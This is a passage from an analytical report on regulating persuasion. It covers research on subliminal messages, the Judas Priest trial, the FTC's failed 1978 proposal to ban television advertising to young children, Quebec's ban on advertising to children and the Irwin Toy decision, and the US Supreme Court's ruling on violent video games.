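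Research on perception also suggests that the influence should be brief. In an experiment, *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation* (Greenwald, Draine and Abrams, 1996) showed people a hidden word followed by a visible one whose meaning they had to judge quickly. The hidden word affected the judgement, so people had processed its meaning. But this happened only when the visible word followed within about a tenth of a second, and the hidden word had no detectable effect on the next trial. Vicary's messages were five seconds apart, and any effect would have had to last until viewers reached the snack counter.

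One study, reported by PsyPost, found a longer-lasting influence. Its researchers discussed whether people can store a hidden message as complex as a claim that a politician will lower taxes. If others can reproduce the finding, political messages would deserve a closer look. Other recent experiments found evidence against it. Participants could not learn which action to take from signals hidden too well to notice, even after learning the task with visible signals.

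### Do the thirst results replicate?

The larger doubt is whether the thirst effect exists at all. In *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice* (2024), Huestegge reported two experiments at the University of Würzburg. The first, with 230 people, compared thirsty and less thirsty participants who had seen either a well-known drink brand or a similar non-word, and some of the results hinted at an effect. The second tested 146 people under only the most favourable condition, with participants made as thirsty as possible, and the effect did not appear. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only effects at least about four times as large as Trappey's higher estimate, so it casts doubt on a strong effect but could have missed a very weak one.

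The thirst studies also belong to research on behavioural priming, the study of how incidental cues change what people do, which has a poor record. In its best-known experiment, John Bargh and colleagues reported in 1996 that people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly. By 2012 researchers had published 15 tests of the idea. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), those tests were compatible with anything from a slightly negative effect to a very large one. Large preregistered replications, in which researchers commit to their analysis before collecting data, then failed to reproduce the effect, and the theorists largely abandoned the work.

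Bargh's participants could see the words, so that failure does not refute the thirst studies, but one criticism applies to both. Replication Index argues that when researchers failed to get Bargh's result, they often published the failure as the discovery of a new condition on which the effect depended. A list of conditions such as thirst, an unfamiliar brand, no warning and no delay might describe a real but delicate effect, or it might come from repeatedly looking for patterns in noise. Strahan and colleagues proposed the thirst condition before the brand experiments, which counts in its favour, but the Würzburg result shows how little we can rely on it.

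Psychologists are still publishing on the subject. *In Visceral Control*, a paper from October 2025, reports that hungry people made more food-related choices after encountering the colour orange. The cues need not be hidden, however, so the paper offers little support for the idea that subliminal messages work.

### The Judas Priest trial

In 1990, before most of these brand experiments, a court in Reno, Nevada, had to decide whether a hidden message could contribute to suicide. The parents of Ray Belknap and James Vance claimed that the words "Do It" were hidden in a song on *Stained Class*. Because the words mean nothing on their own, the parents had to argue that the young men were already suicidal and that the message triggered an existing impulse. This resembles the later claim about thirst, though the act was far graver.

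Timothy Moore, a psychologist who testified for the band, described the case in the *American Psychology-Law Society News* (1997). The parents' most influential expert was Howard Shevrin, who had studied subliminal perception for more than twenty years. He argued that hidden commands are especially powerful because listeners mistake them for their own wishes. When asked before the trial to name one supporting experiment, he said he was relying on hundreds, and eventually mentioned three or four. According to Moore, none came close to showing that a hidden command could change someone's motives. Pratkanis testified about the swapped tapes, which were relevant because people who buy self-help tapes already want to change, so the tapes should have worked if Shevrin was right.

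The judge ruled for the band. He held that the research did not establish that subliminal stimuli could "precipitate conduct of this magnitude", and noted that the strongest evidence had shown only anxiety, distress or tension. He also pointed to other explanations in the young men's lives. Here the court used the science well, because it distinguished an eminent expert's opinion from evidence and required the parents to prove the cause.

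The judge's reasoning about what "subliminal" means was weaker. He found that the words were there, as a chance combination of a guitar chord and a breath, and that they were subliminal because ordinary listeners could not consciously hear them. Moore objected that listeners may also fail to hear a sound because it is too faint for the brain to register at all. A message is subliminal only if the senses detect it while the person remains unaware of it. Only tests on listeners can show that, and nobody had run any. Vicary's flash of 1/3,000 of a second may likewise have been too brief for the eye to detect.

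Moore also thought that a better grasp of the science might have led the judge to dismiss the case before trial. A CBS Records lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Judas Priest Verdict Offers Small Comfort to Music Industry* (1990) put the cost of the defence at hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 1991, after the claim about the power of hidden messages had failed, a federal judge in Georgia still cited the pre-trial ruling that they have no free-speech protection. He did so in a similar suit against Ozzy Osbourne, which he dismissed because the parents could not show that the record contained a hidden message.

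### What remains of the case for the bans

Experiments have not found that subliminal messages can control people's minds, as was feared in 1957. At most, a flashed brand name slightly influences someone who already wants that kind of product and is about to choose, and even that effect may not be real. These findings would remove the justification for a ban based on fear of mind control.

The FCC's 1974 policy and the British statute apply whether or not a subliminal message works. The experiments are still relevant to how much effort regulators should put into enforcement, and they give little reason to search every broadcast frame by frame.

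The experiment with warnings also makes Vicary's rejected offer to announce hidden messages look more reasonable. If the result with the 173 students holds outside the laboratory, an announcement would have removed much of whatever influence the messages had.

Commercial broadcasting was a poor setting for the thirst effect because viewers usually buy the product hours or days after the advertisement. A food-delivery app is closer to the laboratory conditions when someone opens it hungry, because they already have the need and are seconds from choosing. The experiments provide less evidence about messages that people notice without recognising their purpose, such as covert persuasion by a chatbot, because those messages do not depend on going unnoticed.

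## The US attempt to ban television advertising to young children

A four-year-old may enjoy a cereal commercial without knowing that it was made to sell cereal. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to end television advertising to children too young to understand that its purpose was to sell, as part of a wider set of restrictions known as "kidvid". The FTC abandoned the effort three years later, after Congress had cut its powers, although its staff still believed that young children did not understand advertising.

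The staff took part of their argument from the campaign against subliminal messages. In *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006), Tracy Westen, who ran the proceeding, explains that officials considered hidden messages deceptive because they got past people's mental defences. The staff argued that a commercial would do the same to a child who did not know it was a commercial. The FCC had reasoned similarly in 1974, when it declined to ask whether hidden messages worked.

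### The proposal

The FTC was responding to petitions from three advocacy groups: Consumers Union, Action for Children's Television and the Center for Science in the Public Interest. Donald Kennedy, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, supported them because of the risk to children's teeth. The commissioners voted to begin in February 1978 and published their notice on April 27. As Beales (2004) sets it out in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, the proposed rule had three parts:

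- a ban on television advertising of any product, including toys, where a significant proportion of the audience was too young to understand selling intent;
- a ban on television advertising of the foods most harmful to teeth, where a significant proportion of the audience was made up of older children;
- a duty on companies that advertised other sugary foods to older children to pay for balancing messages about nutrition or health.

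"Too young" at first meant under eight, and "older" meant eight to eleven. The FTC also asked for comments on milder measures, such as warnings inside commercials and limits on how many commercials children saw. Its staff knew it would be hard to decide which audiences the rule covered. They expected the commissioners to use their discretion and accepted that no cutoff would be perfect.

### What the FTC knew in 1978

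According to Westen, children aged two to eleven watched about 25 hours of television a week and saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, or about 55 a day. Some 7,000 of the 20,000 were for sugary products. The staff also calculated that the average child received $7 billion worth of advertising between the ages of two and eleven, by multiplying 200,000 viewings by the $35,000 that a typical commercial cost to make. The number of viewings is more informative, because the dollar figure counts the cost of the same commercial again every time a child saw it.

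The strongest evidence was that young children did not understand that commercials are meant to sell. Psychologists told the FTC that some children aged three to five thought television characters were real and lived inside the set. Slightly older children said they could tell a commercial from a programme, but when pressed, they said the difference was that the commercial was funnier. A child can therefore learn to label commercials correctly before understanding that a company wants to sell something. The staff later lowered their age limit from under eight to six and under, which suggests the evidence was clearer for the youngest children than for seven-year-olds.

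Tooth decay was common. In 1978 only 26% of Americans aged 6 to 17 had no cavities in their permanent teeth, and the American Dental Association wanted advertisements for sugary products taken off children's television. But a ban on health grounds needed evidence that commercials made children want the products, that their parents then bought them, that the children ate more sugar overall instead of just switching brands, and that the extra sugar caused decay. Dentists could address the last step, but there was little evidence that television advertising raised sugar consumption.

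To justify compulsory health messages, the FTC had to show an even less direct effect, that commercials for products such as soft drinks gave children lasting false ideas about nutrition. In 1978 Westen and his colleagues were largely speculating about this.

### Why the FTC relied on unfairness

The FTC could legally act only against practices that were "unfair or deceptive", and its notice suggested that advertising to children might be both. But Foote and Mnookin (1980) point out in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade* that the agency relied mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents. Deception was a well-established standard with narrower limits.

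The unfairness standard gave the FTC much more discretion. MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, in *Three Rules and a Constitution*, trace the test to a 1964 FTC rule on cigarette warnings, which the Supreme Court quoted with approval in 1972. The FTC could consider whether a practice offended established public policy, whether it was immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury to consumers. It could also cite a long legal tradition of protecting children. Courts let minors escape contracts, for example, and hold landowners responsible for hazards that attract small children.

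Deception was a reasonably good legal basis for banning advertising to young children, because the argument was that they mistook commercials for something else. It fit older children less well because they knew what a commercial was, so the staff had to argue that sugar commercials deceived them by leaving out the health risks. Relying on deception also limited the remedy. A federal appeals court had ruled in a 1977 case about egg advertising that the FTC could go no further than necessary to prevent deception, and a total ban is about the most restrictive remedy possible.

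Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, gave a more practical reason in a letter to Kennedy in November 1977. He considered children's advertising inherently unfair, and wanted to start with sugary products because their health effects were in dispute. The FTC would then have to prove only that there was a substantial controversy over whether sugared cereals damaged health, not that they did. He called this "a much lower burden of proof".

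This was a precautionary argument, made well before the Rio Declaration. Industries often use scientific doubt to delay rules, but under Pertschuk's approach doubt would have helped the regulator. However, almost any food can become controversial on health grounds, so the test would have excluded few foods. The claim of unfairness would also still have rested on a moral judgement about selling to children, which many people shared but Congress could easily reject.

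### The "national nanny"

On March 1, 1978, the day after the commissioners voted to begin, *The Washington Post* published an editorial titled "The FTC as National Nanny". The *Post* agreed that children should eat less sugar but called the proposal "a preposterous intervention". It argued that the proposal would protect children from their parents' weaknesses and parents from their children's nagging, and that neither was the government's job.

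Pertschuk thought the editorial did more harm than a sober constitutional objection would have. In his lecture *Stoning the National Nanny*, he explains that he had presented the proposal as a defence of the family against companies that turned small children into "programmed pleaders" for their products. After the editorial, opponents could claim to be defending the family against officials who wanted to replace parents. Members of Congress also saw that they could attack the FTC without much political risk, since the ridicule had come from a liberal newspaper.

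The public seems to have sided with the FTC. In *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Advertising Deregulation* (1982), Pertschuk cited a 1979 Harris poll in which 78% supported a ban on broadcast advertising of sugary products to children and 72% supported a ban on all advertising to children under eight. ABC, a television network that sold such advertisements, paid for the poll and had no obvious reason to want that result. But a poll gives little indication of how many supporters would write to Congress.

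The industries cared much more, and according to press reports at the time, they raised $16 million to fight the proposal. Westen puts this at a quarter of the FTC's budget. Cereal, sugar, sweet and toy companies joined with broadcasters, and farmers took part because their wheat went into sugared cereals. Tobacco companies did not advertise to children on television, but they feared they would be next.

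### The chairman in court

In November 1977, before the FTC had proposed anything, Pertschuk gave a speech at an Action for Children's Television conference. He attacked the "moral myopia" of children's television advertising and accused advertisers of exploiting children's trust. The next day he sent the speech to the journalist Colman McCarthy, with a note describing it as groundwork for a "fundamental assault" on television advertising to young children.

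Four trade associations asked Pertschuk to withdraw from the proceeding in May 1978. When he refused, they sued, and Kellogg joined the suit. Judge Gerhard Gesell disqualified him in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978). Congress had given opponents of an FTC rule some of the rights they would have in a trial, including limited cross-examination on disputed facts. Gesell therefore held the commissioners to a standard close to the one for judges, and found that Pertschuk had "conclusively prejudged factual issues" that the proceeding was supposed to settle.

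The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that decision on December 27, 1979. The majority compared rulemaking to legislation because the FTC was setting policy for a whole industry, not judging one company's past conduct. It reasoned that officials who propose a rule must already think there is a problem and need to discuss it in public. It would disqualify a commissioner only on clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind". Judge George MacKinnon reprinted the letters to McCarthy and Kennedy in his dissent. He thought Pertschuk should be disqualified even under the majority's test.

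The majority's standard matters for any rule made on incomplete evidence, because officials have to form a provisional view before the evidence is in. But Pertschuk's letters gave his opponents a good argument that his view was already fixed. He withdrew after winning the appeal so that the proceeding would look fair, leaving four commissioners to decide.

### Congress withdraws the authority

By 1979 the FTC had also angered funeral directors, used-car dealers, insurers and several professions, and they all complained to Congress. Pertschuk later admitted that he had neglected the members who controlled his budget. He had been chairman for nearly a year before he visited Joseph Early, a Democrat on the House subcommittee that handled the FTC's budget. At the hearing that followed, Early asked what the FTC had ever done for the people of Worcester, Massachusetts, and walked out while Pertschuk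 struggled to answer.

In the spring of 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency closed briefly. Congress then passed the FTC Improvements Act of 1980, which *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) describes as the result of a business backlash that also reduced the agency's authority over funerals, insurance, product standards and trademarks.

The Act barred the FTC from issuing a children's advertising rule on grounds of unfairness in the pending proceeding or any "substantially similar" one. It did not mention deception, so the FTC could in theory have continued on that ground, but it had lost its main legal theory.

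In December 1980 the FTC narrowed its definition of unfairness, partly to discourage Congress from going further. It stopped considering whether a practice was immoral. To be unfair, a practice now had to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. A ban on cereal commercials would have been hard to justify under this test, because parents can refuse to buy the cereal. Congress wrote a version of the definition into law in 1994.

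### The 1981 staff report

FTC staff published their final report on March 31, 1981, after collecting more than 60,000 pages of written comments and 6,000 pages of testimony. They concluded that children aged six and under trusted commercials indiscriminately and could not properly evaluate them, which they considered a legitimate cause for public concern. But they found no workable remedy and recommended closing the proceeding. Canada's Supreme Court later relied on the report when it upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children.

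They rejected warnings and explanations because a child who does not understand a commercial will not understand a disclaimer either. The remaining option was a ban, which needed a way to identify the programmes it covered. The obvious method was to set a threshold for the share of the audience aged two to six. At a threshold of either 50% or 30%, the ban would have covered only one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, a much-praised show for young children.

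Young children are a small part of the population and usually watch television with other people, so they rarely make up a large share of a programme's audience. Suppose an evening comedy has 20 million viewers, of whom 2 million are aged two to six, while a preschool programme has 1 million viewers, of whom half are that young. The comedy reaches four times as many young children, but they are only 10% of its audience. A ban with a 30% threshold would cover the preschool programme but not the comedy.

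Lowering the threshold to a 20% share of young children in the audience would have extended the ban to 24 network programmes, most of them on weekend mornings. But up to 80% of the audience for those programmes would have been outside the age group the ban was meant to protect. The gain would also have been small, because only 13% of young children's viewing took place on weekend mornings. An even lower threshold would have extended the ban to ordinary family programmes, which provided much of commercial television's income.

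The 13% figure may understate the ban's effect because it measures all viewing, including hours when the commercials were for cars and detergent. If commercials made for children were concentrated on weekend mornings, a ban during those hours would have removed more than 13% of those commercials. It would still have missed most of the advertising that young children saw, and the FTC had proposed to cover advertising for every product.

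The staff also considered defining the ban by content. Westen recalls that nobody could say whether a commercial "aimed at" young children meant one intended for them or one that affected them. Programmes aimed at young children were also hard to define, because they appealed to older children too. A ban based on popularity would have covered *I Love Lucy*, a comedy made for adults, because it was young children's favourite programme. Broadcasters added that a ban would harm the programmes that served young children best, because advertising paid for them.

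The proposed sugar ban failed because dental researchers did not agree on how to measure a food's tendency to cause decay. Sugar content was a poor guide, because sticky foods stay on the teeth while drinks wash past them. A rule based on decay might have banned commercials for raisins but not for fizzy drinks. Westen remembers potato crisps doing badly on decay, and a Swedish study in which people who ate more chocolate had less decay. The proposal for compulsory health messages failed because the staff could not show that commercials had given children lasting false beliefs about nutrition.

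The commissioners closed the proceeding in the autumn of 1981, and the proposal lapsed without having restricted a single advertisement.

### Two readings of the failure

Pertschuk attributed the defeat to politics. He believed that the proposal had a sound legal basis and public sympathy but rested on "political quicksand". He blamed business money, a more conservative Congress, and his own overconfidence and heated speeches. Westen agrees that the reasons were mainly political, and thinks the FTC should have proposed its remedies one at a time, because combining them united industries that would otherwise have had little reason to help each other. But he also concedes that the staff never quite solved the practical problems.

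Howard Beales, an economist who worked on the proceeding early in his career and later ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, thinks the proposal deserved to fail. He argues that the FTC protects children successfully when parents cannot protect them, but parents can see a box of cereal before they buy it. The FTC's successes include acting against commercials in which toy helicopters seemed to hover but hung from wires, and against telephone lines that invited children to call Santa Claus at $2 for the first minute, which parents discovered on the bill.

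Westen replies that companies would not spend billions on advertising to children if parents made all the decisions. This is a weak reply, because ads can lead children to pester parents who still have the final say. Westen's other reply is better: deceiving a child is wrong whether or not a parent is there to limit the damage. Someone who accepts that will want a rule even if the ads don't make children eat more cereal, while Beales wants evidence of an injury that parents cannot prevent.

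MacLeod and colleagues compare the staff's two reports. In 1978 the staff found no justification for advertising to children and called it unconscionable. By 1981 they accepted that truthful advertising has value and that children can learn from it, and they no longer claimed to know that commercials damaged teeth. MacLeod and colleagues accept that political pressure motivated this reassessment, but argue that the staff based their conclusions on the evidence.

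In the 2004 speech *Competition, Advertising, and Health Claims*, Beales pointed out that three of the four commissioners who had begun the proceeding also voted to close it. Ronald Reagan's election therefore cannot fully explain the closure. Political pressure may still have influenced those commissioners, however, because Congress had since removed their main legal authority and shut down their agency.

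A friendlier Congress would probably not have saved the sugar ban or the health messages, because they lacked evidence, and it would not have changed the television audience figures. It might have allowed the FTC to try something narrower, such as a ban limited to Saturday mornings, and to measure the effect. The political defeat ended any chance of such a trial.

The First Amendment might have stopped even a narrow ban. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that a restriction on truthful advertising must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. MacLeod and colleagues think that the staff's admissions about audiences would have led a court to strike down the ban. Westen answers that the Constitution does not protect deceptive speech. But a commercial that deceives a five-year-old may inform a ten-year-old, and the two sides disagree about which child's understanding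 should determine its legal status. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down limits on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools, partly because they kept information from adults.

Beales adds that children's teeth improved without a ban. The share of children aged 6 to 17 with no cavities in their permanent teeth rose from 26% to 55% in about two decades, partly because of better dental care and fluoridated water. The commercials could still have been harmful, since teeth might have improved faster without them.

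### What governs now

The FCC dropped its own guidelines on advertising time in 1984. Congress returned to the subject with the Children's Television Act of 1990, which the FCC enforces. The Act limits commercials in programmes made for children aged 12 and under to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays.

The Act avoids the audience-share problem by covering programmes made for children up to 12, which are much easier to identify than programmes for children of six and under. If a programme is misclassified, the station also loses only a few minutes of advertising. The FCC enforces the limits, and in 2022 it proposed a fine of more than $2.6 million against Sinclair, a large owner of television stations, for showing Hot Wheels toy commercials during a Hot Wheels programme. But the Act does little about the original complaint, because shortening a commercial break doesn't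 help a four-year-old understand it.

FTC staff later compared children's exposure to television advertising in 1977 and 2004. Children aged two to eleven saw fewer paid advertisements and fewer minutes of advertising in 2004, though they still saw 18,300 paid advertisements a year. The staff found no increase in food advertising, but more of it appeared during children's programmes. The Act may have contributed to the overall fall, but the comparison cannot show this because children's channels and viewing habits had also changed greatly. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Unhealthy food advertising to children* (2022), food still accounted for half of the advertising time on children's shows.

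The advertising industry also polices itself through the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), which it founded in 1974. CARU's guidelines tell advertisers not to exploit children's credulity or advertise unsuitable products to them. In 2004 Beales reported that CARU handled more than 100 cases and inquiries a year, about 8% of them involving food. He considers self-regulatory bodies more flexible than a regulator because the First Amendment does not bind them. But CARU reviews individual advertisements and accepts that companies will advertise to young children.

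Beales's best evidence for industry rules comes from alcohol. Companies had agreed not to advertise where half or more of the audience was under 21. Only half complied in 1999, but after FTC pressure compliance reached 99% in 2003. The kidvid figures are a reason for caution about this success, because a 50% threshold is easy to obey if few popular programmes reach it. Beales notes that such standards don't cover many of the best places to reach young people. The industry later lowered its threshold to 30%.

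The 1980 law that bars the FTC from making a children's advertising rule based on unfairness is still in force. The FTC can bring cases against individual advertisers, as it did over the toy helicopters, and the law does not bar a rule based on deception. Such a rule would still need a workable definition of its audience, which is probably easier to write now for a streaming service with separate children's profiles than it was for a network broadcasting to the whole family.

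## Quebec's ban on advertising to children and the courts

In December 1978, ten months after the FTC voted to begin its kidvid proceeding, Quebec's National Assembly passed a broader ban than the FTC was considering. Section 248 of the province's Consumer Protection Act prohibits commercial advertising directed at anyone under 13, whatever the product or medium. It took effect on April 30, 1980, and is still in force.

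Quebec had regulated advertising to children since 1971, but consumer groups wanted a total ban. They argued that children, especially young ones, had neither the ability nor the money to be consumers in their own right. Both the government and the opposition came to agree, according to *The effects of Quebec's legislation prohibiting advertising intended for children* (1985), by the Federal-Provincial Committee on Advertising Intended for Children. Because this argument is about what children understand and what is fair to them, it does not depend on whether commercials make children eat more sugar, which the FTC staff had been unable to show.

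### Deciding when an advertisement is aimed at a child

Section 249 requires officials and judges to consider the context of an advertisement, in particular the nature and purpose of the goods, how the advertisement presents them, and when and where it appears. Buying time in a programme for adults does not in itself protect an advertiser.

The Office de la protection du consommateur, the provincial agency that enforces the ban, turned these criteria into audience thresholds for television. By 1985 its guide barred advertisements intended mainly for children from any programme in which children aged 2 to 11 made up 5% or more of the audience. Advertisements aimed at both adults and children could run only where that share was below 15%. Programmes above 15% could carry only advertisements for adults that did not arouse children's interest in the product. The thresholds exclude 12-year-olds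 because the ratings company counted them with teenagers.

The FTC staff had found low audience thresholds unworkable, but Quebec could use them because its rule also depends on the advertisement itself. A family comedy with many young viewers can still carry commercials for cars and detergent, so the broadcaster loses only part of its income. The FTC proposal would have removed every commercial from the programmes it covered.

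This approach gives officials much discretion, and some of their decisions looked odd. They prohibited a General Foods commercial for Dream Whip, a dessert topping, because it was too attractive to children. In 1984 McDonald's could not broadcast a commercial in which Ronald McDonald explained why children should wear seat belts. The committee thought such inconsistencies were inevitable, because the Office considered only whether an advertisement was directed at children, not whether it was accurate or useful.

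The regulations also make large exceptions. Under certain conditions, companies may advertise to children in children's magazines, in shop windows and displays, and on containers, wrappers and labels. They may also announce children's shows. A sweet company that cannot run a television commercial aimed at children can still put a bright wrapper at their eye level beside the till. OPHA's 2013 presentation *Marketing to Children Ban* listed shops, packaging, special events and websites among the places where marketing to children continued. The consumer group Option consommateurs writes in *Advertising* that people in Quebec might often feel that the prohibition does not exist.

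### Enforcement

Advertisers can ask the Office for an opinion before they broadcast, and in the 1980s a committee of four officials reviewed these requests. Early enforcement was vigorous. According to Simon's *Irwin Toy Ltd. V. Attorney General Quebec*, a case summary for law students, the toy company Irwin Toy received several warnings in 1980 and eventually faced more than 180 charges.

Later cases were fewer and mostly concerned marketing outside television. In 2009 the food company Saputo was fined $44,000 for promoting snack cakes in daycare centres. General Mills got into legal trouble over its marketing of Lucky Charms cereal. *Why Lucky Charms wasn't so lucky* (Larose, 2013) explains that legislators drafted the ban with television and print in mind, but its wording covers any medium, including websites and direct marketing. Parents can also sue, and in 2018 a Quebec court allowed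 a class action against McDonald's over the toys it sells with children's meals. That case depends partly on how broad the exception for displays is.

A $44,000 fine is small for a national food company. Nobody seems to have published a regular compliance rate for the ban. The closest evidence for television is a 2011 comparison of Quebec and Ontario by Monique Potvin Kent and colleagues, who recorded the programmes that children aged 10 to 12 preferred. The ban did not appear to limit how much food advertising these children saw, although French-speaking children in Quebec saw different foods and marketing techniques. These findings are consistent with companies obeying the law, because the ban covers advertisements aimed at children, not all food advertisements.

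### Irwin Toy in the Supreme Court of Canada

Irwin Toy asked the courts in November 1980 to declare the ban invalid. Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982, and the case became a test of whether the ban violated freedom of expression. Quebec had used a clause that lets a province override some Charter rights for five years, but the override expired in June 1987. Quebec's Court of Appeal had by then found the ban unjustified. In April 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that decision by three votes to two in *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)*.

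All five judges treated advertising to children as protected expression, because it attempts to convey a meaning. Quebec had restricted that meaning on purpose, so it had to justify the ban. Under a test the Court had set out in 1986, the province had to show four things:

- its objective was "pressing and substantial";
- the ban had a rational connection to that objective;
- the ban limited expression as little as possible;
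- the harm done by the ban was not out of proportion to the objective.

In assessing the law's objective, the majority relied heavily on the FTC staff's 1981 report, which concluded that children aged six and under could not properly evaluate commercials. Quebec had passed its law more than two years before the report appeared. The majority held that a government cannot invent a new purpose for a law after passing it, but may use the best evidence available at the time of trial to show that the original purpose still matters. A legislature can therefore act on incomplete evidence and defend the law with later research, if that research supports the original purpose.

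The majority concluded from the report that television advertising to young children was manipulative in itself, because it is meant to persuade people who will always believe it. Because the majority treated the manipulation itself as the harm, Quebec did not have to prove that commercials damaged children's health or changed what their families bought.

The report was much less helpful on children aged 7 to 12. The province filed studies that placed the age at which children come to understand advertising as adults do at different points between seven and adolescence. The Court of Appeal had thought this evidence justified protecting only children aged six and under. The Supreme Court majority answered that the legislature did not have to limit protection to the most clearly vulnerable group, and needed only to use reasonable judgement in drawing the line.

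The higher age limit also has a practical advantage, because children under 13 are easier to separate from the rest of the television audience than the FTC's two- to six-year-olds were. But it restricts commercials that many ten-year-olds understand.

Quebec had the most difficulty meeting the requirement to limit expression as little as possible, because milder measures existed. The other provinces relied mainly on a broadcasters' code, which required advertisers to represent products truthfully and prohibited the use of children's programme characters to sell them. The majority accepted that such measures might serve a more modest goal, but found evidence that a ban was necessary for the goal Quebec had chosen. It refused to make legislatures choose "the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups". On the last requirement, it noted that companies could still advertise children's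 products to parents, and saw lost revenue as the main cost.

The majority deferred to the legislature because it saw the case as a conflict between two groups, advertisers and children, that required weighing disputed social science. It thought elected legislators were better placed than judges to do this, so it asked only whether they had a reasonable basis for their conclusion. It would have been stricter in a criminal case, where the state itself opposes the individual.

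Justice McIntyre dissented, joined by Justice Beetz. He thought no one had shown that advertising put children's welfare at risk. Even if it did, he thought a total ban below an arbitrary age made no attempt at proportionality, and he warned against even small steps towards suppressing expression. His first objection is a good one if harm means poorer health or wasted money, since the province had little evidence of either, but it is much weaker if harm includes exploiting someone who cannot recognise a sales pitch. The judges disagreed mainly about which kind of harm the province had to prove, and more experiments would not have settled that.

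This deference had limits, and in 1995 the Supreme Court struck down Parliament's ban on tobacco advertising. The majority did not require scientifically precise proof, as the Court later recalled in *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI-Macdonald Corp* (2007), but "the absence of virtually any proof" was fatal to the ban. Parliament then passed a narrower law, which the Court upheld in the 2007 case. According to *Balancing the Scales* (2022), a review of these cases, the Court places commercial expression on a continuum of value and weighs it against objectives such as public health.

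### Brown and the violent video games

Uncertain research about children had the opposite effect in the United States. In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors and required an "18" label on the packaging, with fines of up to $1,000. The games industry sued, and lower courts blocked the law. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*.

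Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five of the seven. Video games, like books and films, have full First Amendment protection, and a law restricting them because of their content must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. California had to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it.

California relied mainly on the psychologist Craig Anderson, whose pooled analysis linked violent games to aggressive thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The state conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors. It argued that legislators could make a reasonable prediction from the studies, which is close to what the Canadian majority had allowed. According to *Supreme Court Affirms Invalidation of California* (2011), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the US Supreme Court majority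 allowed that kind of latitude only under less demanding tests. Under strict scrutiny, California "bears the risk of uncertainty".

Scalia had three objections to the studies. Most reported only associations between the games and aggression. The measured effects were tiny, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. These effects were also about the same size as those of television violence, and Anderson had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. Since California did not restrict cartoons, Scalia doubted that the law was really about aggression.

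His claim about size was well supported. Anderson and colleagues' 2010 analysis put the correlation between violent games and aggressive behaviour at roughly 0.2, which would account for about 4% of the variation. His first objection was weaker, because some of the studies were randomised experiments, which provide causal evidence, although only about mild behaviour in a laboratory.

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He thought the law was a modest restriction because parents could still buy the games for their children. He listed studies on both sides, admitted that he lacked the expertise to say who was right, and would have deferred to the legislature because associations of public health professionals had found a significant risk. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by the chief justice, voted to strike down the law because its wording was too vague, but criticised the majority for assuming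 that a new technology was much like an old one.

Calvert, Bunker and Bissell (2012), in *Social Science, Media Effects & The Supreme Court*, argue that the majority set a very high bar for social science, perhaps too high. They also accuse Scalia of inconsistency because, in a case two years earlier, he had accepted that broadcast profanity harms children although there was little empirical evidence for it. The two opinions are easier to reconcile than the paper suggests, because in the earlier case the Court was deciding whether the FCC had explained its policy rationally, which requires much less proof than strict scrutiny.

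*Irwin Toy* and *Brown* came out differently partly because Quebec restricted advertising and California restricted video game sales. American courts protect advertising less than games, so an American ban on children's advertising would face an easier test than California's law did. But the exceptions in Quebec's ban might weaken its defence in an American court, which could ask why a cartoon character is considered manipulative in a television advertisement but not on a cereal box.

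### What the ban changed in Quebec

The 1985 committee could not say whether the ban had met its objective, because nobody had studied children's attitudes and buying in depth. It did find side effects. A study for the Office reported that children's programming in Montreal fell from 64.25 to 48 hours a week between 1979 and 1983, while in Toronto it rose from 50.25 to 59.75. At Montreal's two private stations, it fell from 30.5 hours to 15.5.

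A second study, by the federal Department of Communications, suggests that the ban was less important. Between 1977 and 1983, children's programming fell by 39% and 45% at the same two Montreal stations, but it also fell by 28% at a private station in Toronto, where the ban did not apply. Something other than the ban was probably reducing children's programming, and the ban made the fall steeper. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's French station in Montreal increased its children's programming by 10%, but the ban largely did not affect it because it had carried no advertising in these programmes since 1975.

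The ban had a modest effect on advertising spending. Quebec's Department of Communications attributed a loss of $8.2 million to it, in a market worth about $700 million a year.

In 1990 the marketing scholar Marvin Goldberg published the first careful attempt to measure the ban's effect on children. As the committee had noted, American stations were outside the reach of Quebec law and still carried commercials for children. English-speaking children in Montreal watched these stations more than French-speaking children did. Goldberg used this difference as a natural experiment and questioned nearly 500 children aged about 9 to 12, from both language groups and from richer and poorer families.

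English-speaking children recognised more toys and reported having more children's cereals at home. Goldberg also found that, within each language group, children who watched more American children's television reported more of these cereals. Different tastes in breakfast could explain the gap in cereals between the two communities, but comparing children within one language group largely removes that explanation.

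Goldberg had no measurements from before 1980, so he could not show that the difference between the groups grew after the ban. Parents who let children watch a great deal of American television may also be more willing to buy sugary cereals. The children reported which cereals were in the house, which is a poor measure of how much sugar they ate. By contrast, the advertisers' association reported that sales of presweetened cereals per person rose 17% in Quebec between 1979 and 1983 and fell 1% in Canada as a whole. But those figures cover the whole population and come from a body that opposed the ban, so Goldberg's comparison is the better evidence.

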